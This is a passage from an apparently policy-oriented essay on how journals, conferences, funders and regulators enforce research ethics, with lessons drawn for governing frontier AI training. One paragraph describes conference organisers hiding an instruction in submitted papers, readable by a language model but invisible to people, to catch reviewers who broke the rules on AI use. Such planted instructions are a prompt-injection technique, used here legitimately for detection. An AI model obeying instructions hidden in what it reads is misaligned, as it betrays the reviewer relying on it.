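The other was the publication of results. The ICMJE did not require anyone to post them. It promised only that a registry summary of fewer than 500 words would not count as prior publication, so authors could post one and still submit their paper to a journal. It also suggested that anyone who wanted to go further consider asking for such a summary if the results were still unpublished 24 months after data collection ended. Journals could do little more, because they cannot put pressure on a company that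 does not want to publish a failed trial.

Governments later took over part of the enforcement. A US law of September 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and devices and required sponsors to post results, so registrations since then do not reflect the influence of journals alone. The growth of the databases also cannot show what share of trials complies, because no one has a list of unregistered trials.

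Trial reports now routinely include a registration number, but someone still has to check it. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported that a journal was investigating a paper on a heart device because the paper listed the wrong trial's registration number. Anyone who had looked up the number before publication could have seen the mismatch.

### Transplant research from China

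For many years surgeons in China transplanted organs taken from executed prisoners. *Execution by organ procurement* (2022) cites the leader of the country's transplant sector, who wrote in 2007 that prisoners were the source of effectively 95% of all transplanted organs. National policy permitted this, but international professional standards did not, because a prisoner facing execution cannot consent freely. The standards also called on journals not to publish research that used such organs. According to *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (2026), the national transplant committee announced on 3 December 2014 that the practice would end on 1 January 2015.

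In 2019 Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University in Sydney, and colleagues published a study in *BMJ Open* of papers in English-language journals on patients who had received a heart, liver or lung in mainland China. They found 445 papers published from January 2000 to April 2017, covering 85,477 transplants. Of these papers, 412 (92.5%) did not say whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 (99%) did not report that the donors had consented. Yet 324 (73%) reported approval by an ethics committee.

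The last figure is so high because the approval covered the studies' participants, who were the patients receiving organs, and not the people the organs came from. These patients had usually agreed to the use of their records, and a committee had reviewed the plan. An editor who checked for approval and consent would have found both, even though the paper did not mention the person whose liver was transplanted.

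Given the 95% figure, most of the organs in the earlier papers must have come from prisoners, although a paper's silence does not prove where any particular organ came from. Explicit denials were not reliable either. Nineteen papers stated that no prisoners' organs were involved, but they reported on 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. *Retraction* (2019), another *PLOS ONE* notice, reports that the journal asked for documents or consent forms to support one such denial and received none.

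Rogers and colleagues called on journals to retract the papers while investigating each one. Journals retracted or flagged more than 40 soon afterwards, but the effort then slowed. Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* counted 44 retractions among the 445 papers by October 2025, or about 10%. At least 17 others still carried an "expression of concern", a temporary warning to readers, from 2019 or 2020.

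Thirteen retractions in 2025 cited the 2019 study, including eight that a single liver journal issued on 10 October. Rogers's team had not followed up with the journals after publishing its call, but the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China, a campaign group, had. Elsevier, which publishes the liver journal, said those eight retractions resulted from the coalition's contact in August 2023. Elsevier first learned of the problem then, more than four years after the study came out. In late 2024 and 2025 Simone Francis, a volunteer with the coalition, also emailed all 173 journals the study had named. Some never answered. Rogers thought these emails might explain the recent rise in retractions.

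At least two more retractions followed in 2026. In July, *Transplant International* retracted a 2015 paper on emergency liver transplants performed in Guangzhou between 2006 and 2010. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2026), the authors and their hospital had ignored several formal requests for donor details. The journal bars research that uses the organs of executed prisoners, but it acted only after someone pointed out that the paper was on Rogers's list.

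The second paper, published in *Molecular Oncology* in 2012, drew on transplants performed between 2002 and 2007. It named two hospital review boards that had approved the study and stated that the patients had consented. The journal retracted it in August 2026. *RETRACTION* (2026) explains that all the transplants took place before China had a voluntary donation programme and that the authors had not replied to questions. The editors also found duplicated graphs, some of which a reader had reported on a public website as early as 2017. Because the notice gives both reasons, it is unclear whether the doubts about the donors alone would have led to a retraction.

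Retraction may not have hurt the authors' careers much. In November 2026, *Red Flags Part 2*, a report by the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China, said that physicians whom a peer-reviewed study had linked to unlawful or unethical organ removal were still active across China. The coalition is a campaign group, and its report covers doctors' careers in general, not these retractions. But if the report is right, being named in the scientific literature did not force those doctors out of medicine.

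### Why checks before publication worked better

The registration rule succeeded mainly because of its timing. Researchers had to register a trial before enrolling anyone, and the database recorded the date, so those who waited until the paper was ready could not fix the mistake. The journal could also still refuse to publish. In the transplant cases, the researchers had already been published, and perhaps promoted as a result. Many did not reply when the journals finally wrote to them.

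Editors could also check compliance with the rule easily. An editor with a registration number can look up the entry in minutes, in a database that the author does not control. An editor who wants to establish where a liver came from needs records, sometimes twenty years old, from a hospital in another country, and must ask the people under suspicion for them. Even ordinary ethics statements can be hard to find, because authors scatter them through methods sections, acknowledgements and supplements. Badia and colleagues trained several small language models to pick out such statements in 120 articles. The best scored 0.61 overall, where 1 is perfect, and even a perfect score would not have shown that the statements were true.

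The registration rule also keeps an unregistered trial out of the journal unless an editor makes an exception, whereas a published paper stays in the literature unless an editor removes it. Removing it means opening an inquiry, perhaps quarrelling with the authors, and admitting that the journal made a mistake. Elsevier leaves each decision to the editor-in-chief of the journal concerned. With 173 journals involved, every editor could wait for others to move first.

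The comparison is not entirely fair to the transplant editors. Registering a trial takes an honest researcher an hour or two of form-filling, whereas a strict rule on donors would have shut Chinese surgeons out of international journals for years over a practice that their own government allowed. Counting registry entries is also a much more lenient test than counting retractions. Registration's record would look weaker if it were judged by complete entries and published results.

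A few journals did try to screen papers by the origin of the organs. Before Rogers's study appeared, Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* would no longer consider papers on human organ transplants unless the authors could substantiate that the donor had consented without coercion. This condition puts the burden of proof on authors while they still want the journal to publish their work. It is also more demanding than the usual request for a statement, because researchers who made a false denial would have had to produce the donors' consent forms before publication instead of ignoring a letter about them years later.

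## What publication rules can reach in AI research

AI researchers publish much of their most influential work at conferences, where volunteers review each paper and a few programme chairs make the final decisions. Three of the largest are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Their chairs have roughly the same power as medical journal editors, and since 2020 they have used some of it to ask authors about ethics.

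### From impact statements to a code of ethics

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. In its call for papers, reproduced in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, NeurIPS also warned that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality.

Many authors doubted that the statements mattered. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) reports a survey in which more than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed that reviewers ignored the statements completely, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. The organisers had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, though they could still reject it because of the research itself. That distinction may explain why *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation*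 (2022) reports that NeurIPS could not reject papers solely on ethical grounds in 2020, although the chairs' account lists four such rejections.

A year later NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist of more specific questions. Authors who had used paid online workers or other human participants had to say whether they had included the participants' instructions, described any ethics approval, and estimated the hourly wage. ICLR introduced a code of ethics the same year, and NeurIPS published its own in 2023.

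### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist. A reviewer who suspects a breach of the code can flag the paper, and ethics reviewers then comment on it, but only the programme chairs can reject it, which the NeurIPS handbook allows "in extreme cases". The chairs can also withdraw a published paper and inform the author's employer. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as "not a disciplinary or punitive" one. It adds that when the chairs rejected papers for gross violations, they gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

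The code covers privacy, consent, pay, bias, surveillance and security, mostly through requests that researchers consider and disclose risks. It firmly prohibits a few things, including research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards". The code does not limit the size of the models developers train or what developers do with them before release.

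ICML still requires an impact statement, but it supplies a stock text that authors may copy word for word. The text mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors must discuss risks directly associated with their methods or data, but ICML's *Research Ethics* does not require them to deal comprehensively with risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". This concession is reasonable for a slightly faster training algorithm, but it also covers much of what people fear from frontier AI, which is general-purpose by definition and whose worst harms are still speculative.

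### How often ethics review stops a paper

The conferences have published only part of their enforcement record. For 2020, *The Ethics Board* (Computational Complexity, 2021) quotes the NeurIPS chairs' account. The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and NeurIPS (2023). The last row covers the main computational linguistics conference and comes from ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

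| Conference | Papers flagged | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 sent to ethics review | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | No count of rejections |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | Rejection recommended for 4 |

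The rows are not strictly comparable. In 2020 NeurIPS sent flagged papers to ethics review only if they had strong technical reviews, but in 2021 every flagged paper qualified. Luccioni and colleagues also give higher flag counts for 2022 than the conference published a year later. Even so, reviewers flagged about 3 to 4% of submissions from 2021 to 2023, and where the chairs published outcomes, they rejected very few papers on ethical grounds.

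A review process can succeed even if it rejects few papers. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 eventually met the conditions and appeared. The chairs rejected the ninth because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the deadline. Bengio and colleagues wanted reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", and some authors told them the comments had improved their papers.

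Flagging papers for ethics review was close to arbitrary, though. As an experiment, NeurIPS had two separate committees review 882 of the 2021 submissions. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Some reviewers flagged papers because they found them badly presented. Others missed papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the chairs found those papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names. An author with a questionable study therefore had a fair chance of escaping ethics review.

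### What conferences punish more readily

In 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, over a different offence. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI language models when writing their reviews but used them anyway (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). To check, the chairs hid an instruction in each submitted paper that a language model would read but a person would not see. The instruction was to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews. If the offending reviewer was also the designated reviewer for a paper of their own, the chairs rejected that paper.

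ICLR was similarly strict about invented references, which language models often produce. It treated breaches of its rules on AI use as violations of its code of ethics (ICLR, 2026). Software compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases, at least three people checked every paper it flagged, and the chairs rejected those with confirmed fabrications. In total, ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 papers for breaking its rules on procedure or content, including these. Its account does not give a separate number for papers rejected because the research might harm people.

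These offences damage the conference itself, and the chairs can detect them from documents they already have. Medical editors similarly reported fraudulent data more readily than missing consent. Conferences are evidently willing to reject hundreds of papers when the rule is clear and they have the evidence.

Another example comes from computer security, where the USENIX Security conference made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, surprising many authors. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the first round had a rejection rate of over 20%, mainly because papers lacked the section. Judging whether a section is sincere is much harder than spotting that it is missing, and several of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too many rules would lead authors to have language models write it.

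### How AI papers report the treatment of people

AI research also uses human participants, often people paid small sums online to label data or rate a model's answers. The conferences' rules on human participants overlap with the Declaration of Helsinki, so this is the fairest place to compare AI research with medical research.

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) read 143 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 whose authors had collected data from data enrichment workers. The share that disclosed payment rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, when the NeurIPS checklist first included a question about wages. The share that mentioned ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%, although the checklist covered that too. The pay question applied to anyone who had paid a worker, but authors could skip the ethics approval question if they thought they did not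 need approval, and many were unsure whether a paid worker counted as a human subject. At ICLR, where authors were asked under the code to assess and report the need for approval, one of 40 such papers mentioned ethics review in 2021 and three of 24 in 2022.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt also compared psychology and AI papers in Springer journals. Springer's policy for all its journals requires a statement that an ethics committee approved or exempted the study and that the researchers followed the Declaration of Helsinki or comparable standards. In 2021, 72% of the psychology papers they examined reported ethics review, but only 21% of the AI papers did. Some of the difference arises because psychologists mostly study people's behaviour, while AI researchers more often pay people to judge a model's output. But even among AI papers from 2018 to 2021 that did study behaviour, the share was 24%,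 against 73% in psychology. Psychologists had long used ethics committees before submitting to journals, and the publisher's rule alone did not lead AI researchers to do the same.

*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) made a broader count, using a language model to read every paper from NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and from AAAI, another large AI conference, from 2021 to 2023. About 9% of the papers had collected original data from people. Of these, 25.8% reported independent ethics review and 17.5% reported consent. At NeurIPS, 53.6% of these papers reported review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. McKee's NeurIPS figure is much higher than Hawkins and Mittelstadt's, probably because McKee included every kind of study with human data. When Hawkins and Mittelstadt looked only at behavioural studies at NeurIPS, their figure was 45%.

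Both counts are several years old, and neither concerns the dangers specific to frontier AI. But they suggest that a conference can quickly change what authors write by asking a plain question, and that a checklist is not enough to get authors to seek independent review.

### Publishing without an editor

Frontier developers can avoid these rules because they do not need a conference to publish. Before or during review, both NeurIPS and ICML let authors post a preprint, a public version of a paper that no reviewer has approved. If either conference rejects the paper, its authors can choose to display it on the conference's reviewing site, marked as rejected. Either way, the results are public and the authors lose only the conference's endorsement.

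That endorsement matters a lot to a doctoral student looking for a job, but less to a company selling a model, because customers can try the product themselves. Companies build most frontier models, partly because the work requires so much money and computing power. McKee points out that these requirements give technology companies disproportionate influence over AI research.

A company usually announces a new model in a technical report or a system card (a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safety tests), and it chooses what to include. NeurIPS, by contrast, requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, which might include the code, the data or the computing power used. A company that regards its training methods as trade secrets therefore has a commercial reason not to submit a paper on its main model, even without any ethical rule.

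A developer can also train and use a model without writing a paper about it. No programme chair could have objected to OpenAI's unannounced training runs of May and June 2026, because nobody had submitted a paper about them.

Still, conferences have some influence inside companies. Industry researchers submit papers, review them and help run the review process. The two chairs of ethics review at NeurIPS in 2026 work at Microsoft Research and Intel. Companies hire people who want to keep publishing and who may care what their peers think of their work. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal ethics reviews of research projects and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. If so, the NeurIPS process changed how some large institutions approve research, even though it led to few rejections. However, Luccioni and colleagues ran that process themselves,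 and they do not report whether any of the internal reviews stopped a project.

System cards and technical reports also suggest that companies value a reputation for openness. Outsiders can criticise what these documents contain and notice what they omit. But no editor can require a better answer before publication, and the company can leave the document unchanged despite criticism.

### A registration rule for training runs

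Medical journals changed behaviour most when they refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Security researchers have discussed borrowing the idea. Hantke and colleagues describe proposals to register studies beforehand and to create shared boards for early ethics review, because conferences usually judge a study only after it is over.

If NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR jointly adopted such a rule for frontier AI, they would refuse papers from any developer that had begun a training run above a set amount of computation without first entering it in a public register. Each entry would list the start date, the planned computation and the safety tests due before anyone used the model.

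A drug company wants to publish its trial, so under the medical rule a journal can refuse that paper. An AI company may not plan to submit a paper about its frontier model, so conferences would have to refuse its other papers, including those by employees who had nothing to do with the training run. Many reviewers would consider that unfair. It would also give those employees a reason to press their managers to register the run, and most of the rule's force would come from that pressure.

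Suppose a company with a large research department starts an unregistered training run in March. Its engineers use the new model internally from July, and the company starts selling it in November. Conference organizers don't know about the model until it goes on sale, so they keep accepting the company's papers. In November they look for a registration dated before March, find none, and reject the company's submissions to ICML in January, six months after its engineers began using the model.

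If the company had never released the model, the conferences would probably not have found out unless an employee had told them. The rule would therefore penalise a company that released an unregistered model more reliably than one that kept it for internal use. Medical editors could not see unpublished trials either, but this was less of a problem because a company that hid a trial also gave up the benefit of publishing it. An AI company can still benefit from a hidden model by having it write code or run experiments.

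Companies that publish widely and recruit from universities would be the most likely developers to comply. Registration would be a small burden for them, as it was for most drug companies, and exclusion would be embarrassing. University groups would also comply, since their members' careers depend on these conferences, but few could afford a training run large enough to count.

The rule would not cover a company that had stopped submitting papers, or whose researchers were content with preprints. Nor would it cover any training run below the threshold, however capable the resulting model. Developers could register a modest run and then keep training the same model, unless the rule counted later training towards the total. Some authors might list a university affiliation and leave out the company, though this would be riskier because NeurIPS already requires authors to disclose funding and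 financial ties if their paper is accepted.

Even full compliance would not stop a dangerous training run, because a developer could register it, describe the safety tests in one vague sentence, and start training the next day. The register would give outsiders advance notice and a dated record to compare with what the company did later. The conferences could then add conditions, for example that an independent committee approve the run before training began. Each condition would make the rule more useful but harder to follow, and a company that found it too burdensome could stop submitting papers to the conferences and continue training models.

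## Funders and ethics committees as enforcers

Funders can withhold money before research begins, whereas journal editors can refuse a paper only after the research is done. The US federal government paid for so much medical research that its conditions reached hundreds of hospitals and universities. Those conditions made ethics committee review routine at these institutions several years before the Declaration of Helsinki mentioned it.

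### The funding rule of 1966

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had required committee approval since 1953 for research on people at its own hospital in Maryland. William Stewart, the US Surgeon General, extended committee review to outside researchers with grants from the Public Health Service (PHS), the NIH's parent body. In *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*, Stewart (1966) announced that from 8 February the PHS would award no grant for research on people unless the applicant explained how a committee of the researcher's colleagues would first review the plan. The committee had to independently assess the subjects' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and possible medical benefits.

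In July Stewart applied the policy to nearly all PHS awards and asked each institution for a general assurance, a written promise describing its committee and procedures. After 1 November the PHS would not consider an institution's application for research on people unless the institution had an approved assurance. A university that failed to set up a committee therefore put the grants of all its medical researchers at risk.

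*Report on Charge III*, a federal panel's review of the system by Katz, Brown and colleagues, reports that more than 700 American research institutions set up committees to satisfy the government. It also cites a survey in which 85% of committees reviewed all the clinical research at their institutions, whoever was paying for it. The funding condition thus protected many people in studies that the government did not fund. Australia later used the same method. *The role of HRECs in regulating medical research* reports that review became compulsory in 1976 for anyone seeking money from the national medical research council, and that eligibility for this money was a key reason institutions set up committees.

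### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

The 1966 policy did not cover the government's own research, which included the PHS's Tuskegee syphilis study. Most of the men who attended the study's clinic thought they were receiving treatment for "bad blood", according to *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research*. In 1967 the PHS introduced committee review for its own research, but it did not require committees to keep checking studies under way and relied on investigators to report important changes. The Tuskegee study continued until 1972, when it became a public scandal.

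The government then appointed the panel that produced *Report on Charge III*. Jay Katz, who had argued that journals should publish unethical research so that the public could judge it, led this part of the panel's work. Katz and colleagues called committee review an important advance but only "a qualified success". They wanted Congress to create a permanent board, independent of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, with power over all federally supported research on people. They did not trust a department that conducted and funded so much research to regulate it dispassionately.

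Congress took a smaller step with the National Research Act (US Congress, *Public Law 93-348*, 1974), which set up a temporary commission of eleven members, only five of them researchers, to study the ethics of research and make recommendations. The Act also directed the department to require an ethics committee, or IRB, at every institution that applied for a PHS grant for research on people. The PHS could have withdrawn its 1966 policy at any time, but only Congress could repeal the Act. A later statute (US Code, *42 USC 289a1*) bars the health secretary from funding a study that needs IRB review unless a majority of the reviewing board has recommended approval.

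Six weeks before the Act, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued its own detailed regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974). If an institution seriously broke them, the department could suspend or end its grant. It could also hold past failures against later applicants, including individual researchers whose earlier failures had not involved federal money. The draft would also have let the department bar individuals from leading funded projects. The department dropped that provision after critics objected that it lacked due process and interfered in the relationship between employer and employee.

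### How law and code strengthened each other

The Declaration had some influence on the American rules. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) reports that the NIH's 1971 guide for institutions adopted the principles of both the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration. The 1974 regulations required each institution to state the principles it would follow and allowed it to use an existing code. A hospital could therefore adopt the Declaration in a formal promise to the government, though federal policy prevailed where the two conflicted.

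The World Medical Association (WMA) took up committee review in October 1975, fifteen months after the National Research Act. Jokstad presents this as a rapid adoption of the American requirement. The WMA also had other models, since Swedish and British institutions had begun setting up committees in the 1960s, according to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*. The WMA's version was weaker than the American law because the committee could only comment and advise. But the WMA also told researchers to describe the ethical issues in every protocol and state that the research complied with the Declaration. A doctor who thought it essential not to ask a patient for consent had to explain why in the protocol, for the committee to read.

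The law gave committees power over grant money, while the Declaration recommended committees to doctors in countries that American grants did not reach. Over the next decade, journals reported new committees in countries including Japan, Norway and Malaysia. The timing is consistent with the Declaration having had an influence, but each country also had its own laws and scandals, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

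### One approval, step by step

The 1974 federal regulations already contained the main parts of the current American procedure, though the details differ. If a hospital doctor wanted a federal grant in 1975 to test a new drug on patients, the hospital first had to have an assurance on file listing the members of its ethics committee, their qualifications and any ties they had to the hospital.

The doctor writes a protocol and a consent form. Patients must learn the purpose of the procedures, the risks and discomforts, the likely benefits and any alternative treatment. They must also know that they can ask questions and leave the study at any time. The doctor may not use the form to ask them to give up their legal rights if the hospital is negligent.

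A committee of at least five people reviews the plan. The members can't all work for the hospital or belong to the same profession, and a member with a conflicting interest may supply information but not take part in the review. The committee decides whether the benefit to the patient and the value of the knowledge together outweigh the risk. It can approve the plan, reject it or demand changes, such as a lower dose or closer monitoring. The hospital's managers may block a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected or remove conditions it has set.

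If the committee approves, the hospital certifies this to the department. For new drugs, it also certifies that a 30-day wait has ended. The department then reviews the application itself and may consult outside experts. It can approve or refuse the grant, postpone a decision, or forbid particular procedures.

If the committee refuses, the doctor can revise the plan and try again. Katz and colleagues explain that, under the policy in force when they wrote, nobody could appeal a refusal to the department, and the study could not receive federal money. A drug company might still pay for the study, unless the hospital's committee also reviewed privately funded work.

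After approving a study, the committee must review it again at intervals, and the doctor must promptly report proposed changes and unexpected problems.

### Where committees fail

This procedure depends on people who may not be independent. The committees of 1966 consisted of the researcher's colleagues, whose employer stood to receive the grant. In 1973 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed that every committee, and every quorum of it, include at least one person the institution did not employ. Institutions replied that suitable outsiders were hard to find and that an absent outsider could delay urgent decisions. The department kept the requirement for the committee but dropped it for the quorum, so a hospital could appoint one outsider and approve a study at a meeting the outsider did not attend.

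Committees can also reach different decisions about similar studies. Katz and colleagues blamed vague standards and the lack of any system for publishing decisions, which left each committee to decide for itself. They used Tuskegee to show how much the guidelines left open. A committee reviewing that study would have had to decide, for example, when to tell the men about penicillin, but the guidelines did not specify how much proof a new treatment needed before patients should be told about it.

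*Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* describes a more recent example, in which two studies of hospitals and health systems received "widely divergent levels of IRB review". American regulations define research on human subjects in terms of individuals, and few guidelines exist for studies of institutions.

Katz and colleagues also found that committees often neglected to monitor research after approving it because the department had never defined what monitoring involved. Researchers often obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance". A committee that met to read protocols would not have noticed, since the signed forms looked the same whether or not the consent was real. The panel also found that the department had no effective procedure for dealing with those who ignored its policy.

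Most of these findings date from the early 1970s, when many committees were only a few years old, so they cannot show how well committees work now. But the doubts have lasted. Homedes and Ugalde (2025) titled their paper *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* ("Do we expect too much of existing research ethics committees?").

### Registering trials and publishing results

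Funders have since added duties that continue after a study ends. The NIH, for example, now expects the researchers it funds to register their trials and post the results in the US government's public database. A funder can withhold the next grant from a researcher who does not report a disappointing result, while a journal cannot make a researcher submit one.

That threat works only if the funder carries it out. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020 and found that only about half had met the reporting requirements. The NIH had continued to fund new research by people who had not reported. Missing results are easy to detect because the database records when they were due, so the NIH's main failure was in not enforcing the requirements. A funder may hesitate to cut off a productive laboratory over paperwork, especially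 if doing so would also end a study that patients depend on.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American ethics committees are poorly placed to review AI research. Much of it has no human participants, and under federal rules the committees should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider such effects. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year.

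The panel works with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds research across the university. Applicants submit a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. In an early version of the process, many applicants argued only that the risks were unlikely, so the panel began to require specific design decisions.

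HAI first selects, on scientific merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two panel members then read each one, usually one from the project's field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and may ask the researchers to respond. HAI releases no money until the process is complete, but it makes the final decision and could fund a project against the panel's advice.

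In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. These are the researchers' own opinions, and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand. A few researchers had applied to the programme partly because of the review.

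One team planned to develop a noninvasive way to detect stress in people at work. They acknowledged in their statement that repressive governments or oppressive employers could use the method for surveillance, but they promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked which specific design features would address the risk. After a meeting, the researchers promised to explain the importance of the method's privacy protections in every paper they published about it. The panel accepted this, although the promise would not bind an employer who built a version without those protections.

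Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Reviewers had raised concerns about bias in 80% of the HAI projects and about deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They first proposed to publicise its proper uses and monitor its users. The panel asked for stronger measures. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists but found the existing guidance inadequate. The panel then began developing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

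If no reasonable precaution is enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Stanford HAI does not report how often this has happened. The record shows that a university can review all the AI projects in a grant programme before they begin, and that most researchers will tolerate it, but it is much weaker evidence that such a panel would stop a project its funder badly wanted.

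### Public funders and European ethics appraisal

Larger funders have often asked about benefits more than harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) found that the NSF, the British funder UKRI and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme asked applicants about the impact of their work, but framed the question around public benefit, which gave applicants little reason to mention dangers. Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF extend its question on "broader impacts" to cover possible harm to society.

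The EU also has a separate ethics appraisal with more force. Under the 2021 regulation for Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, applicants assess the ethical issues in their own proposals. The European Commission screens proposals for serious issues and can send difficult ones to ethics experts for a fuller assessment. It can also check projects while they run, and it must reject or end any project that it finds ethically unacceptable. Unlike an American committee's power over research, the Commission's doesn't depend on the work involving human subjects, but it covers only projects in the Commission's own programme.

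### Who pays for frontier AI

Grants are tiny beside what companies spend. Stanford's review covered $67 million over about five years, or roughly $420,000 per proposal. The NSF's whole budget has been about $9 billion a year. Meta alone reported capital spending of more than $70 billion for 2025, much of it on data centres and their computers. Not all of that paid for frontier AI, and capital spending is not a research budget, but the gap is so large that no condition on public grants could have much direct effect on Meta.

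The 1966 rule worked because hospitals and universities needed the government's money. Frontier developers need money too, but it comes from investors, customers and, at the largest companies, profits from their other lines of business. They also need computing power, which many of them rent from cloud providers, and advanced chips, which only a few suppliers can design and make.

These businesses would not have to judge a model's danger themselves. The PHS required each institution to have a local committee and mostly left the judgement of individual studies to it. An investor or cloud provider could likewise require a developer to have an independent committee approve each large training run, and could adopt the 1974 rule that managers may not overturn a refusal. It would need a stricter quorum rule than the 1974 one, so that a company's employees could not approve a run by themselves.

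Investors could pay in instalments and release each one only after the ethics committee approved the next stage of work. A young company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, so the threat of withholding an instalment would be serious. However, investors profit if the model succeeds and lose money if a review delays it. A developer with several offers could also choose the investor who asked the fewest questions. Google and Meta can pay for their models out of their own earnings.

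**Cloud providers** can monitor the work more closely than most funders can. They know how much computing power a customer is using and when a large job starts, and they could cut off access halfway through. But they may not know what the customer is training, and customers pay them partly to keep that private. The largest providers also have a financial interest in AI development. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google trains frontier models in its own data centres.

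Chip suppliers are fewer still, and a developer that lost access to the best chips would quickly fall behind. But a supplier has most of its influence before the sale, because afterwards the buyer can use the chips for years, for any purpose, and the supplier can only threaten to withhold the next order. A supplier that refused to sell would also lose some of its biggest customers, and developers in China could buy from domestic suppliers instead.

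The strongest argument for using these businesses is that they could act before a model exists, without waiting for a treaty or for a developer to submit a paper. The main difficulty is that they compete. In 1966 one public agency controlled money that hundreds of institutions needed, and it did not lose business by setting conditions. A cloud provider acting alone would probably lose customers to rivals, and if all the providers agreed to refuse a customer, they could face trouble under competition law. A government could remove both problems by imposing the same condition on every provider, as Congress did for medical research when it wrote committee review into law, but the condition would then rest on a statute rather than on a professional code alone.

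## The dispute over placebo controls and the FDA's break with the Declaration

A drug company can do without public grants, but it cannot sell a medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For decades the FDA accepted certain foreign trials as evidence only if the researchers had followed the Declaration of Helsinki or a more protective local law. This probably made the FDA the Declaration's strongest enforcer. It dropped the requirement in 2008, after years of argument over the Declaration's clause about placebos.

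### Placebos where a treatment already exists

A placebo-controlled trial compares a new treatment with an inactive one, such as a sugar pill, while an active-controlled trial compares it with an existing effective treatment. The dispute is over patients who could have had an effective drug but went without it because they joined a trial. Hardly anyone objects to a placebo when no treatment exists.

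From 1975 the Declaration appeared to rule out placebo controls where a proven treatment existed. It required that every patient in a medical study, "including those of a control group, if any", get the best proven diagnosis and treatment, though the sentence did not mention placebos. In 1996 the WMA added that researchers could still use a placebo where no proven method existed, which implied that they could not use one elsewhere. Taken literally, the rule applied to trials for minor conditions such as headaches as well as serious ones such as cancer.

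Many researchers used placebos anyway. In 1994 the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Karin Michels drew attention to this in "The continuing unethical use of placebo controls", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They and other critics blamed the FDA in particular, because it wanted placebo-controlled trials as evidence that a drug worked.

In *The Ethics of Placebo-Controlled Trials*, Emanuel and Miller (2001) considered it unethical that researchers in the early 1990s tested the drug ondansetron against a placebo. A trial had shown by 1981 that an older drug, metoclopramide, reduced vomiting after chemotherapy. By the early 1990s doctors routinely gave patients something to prevent the vomiting, and other researchers were comparing new drugs with existing treatments instead of placebos.

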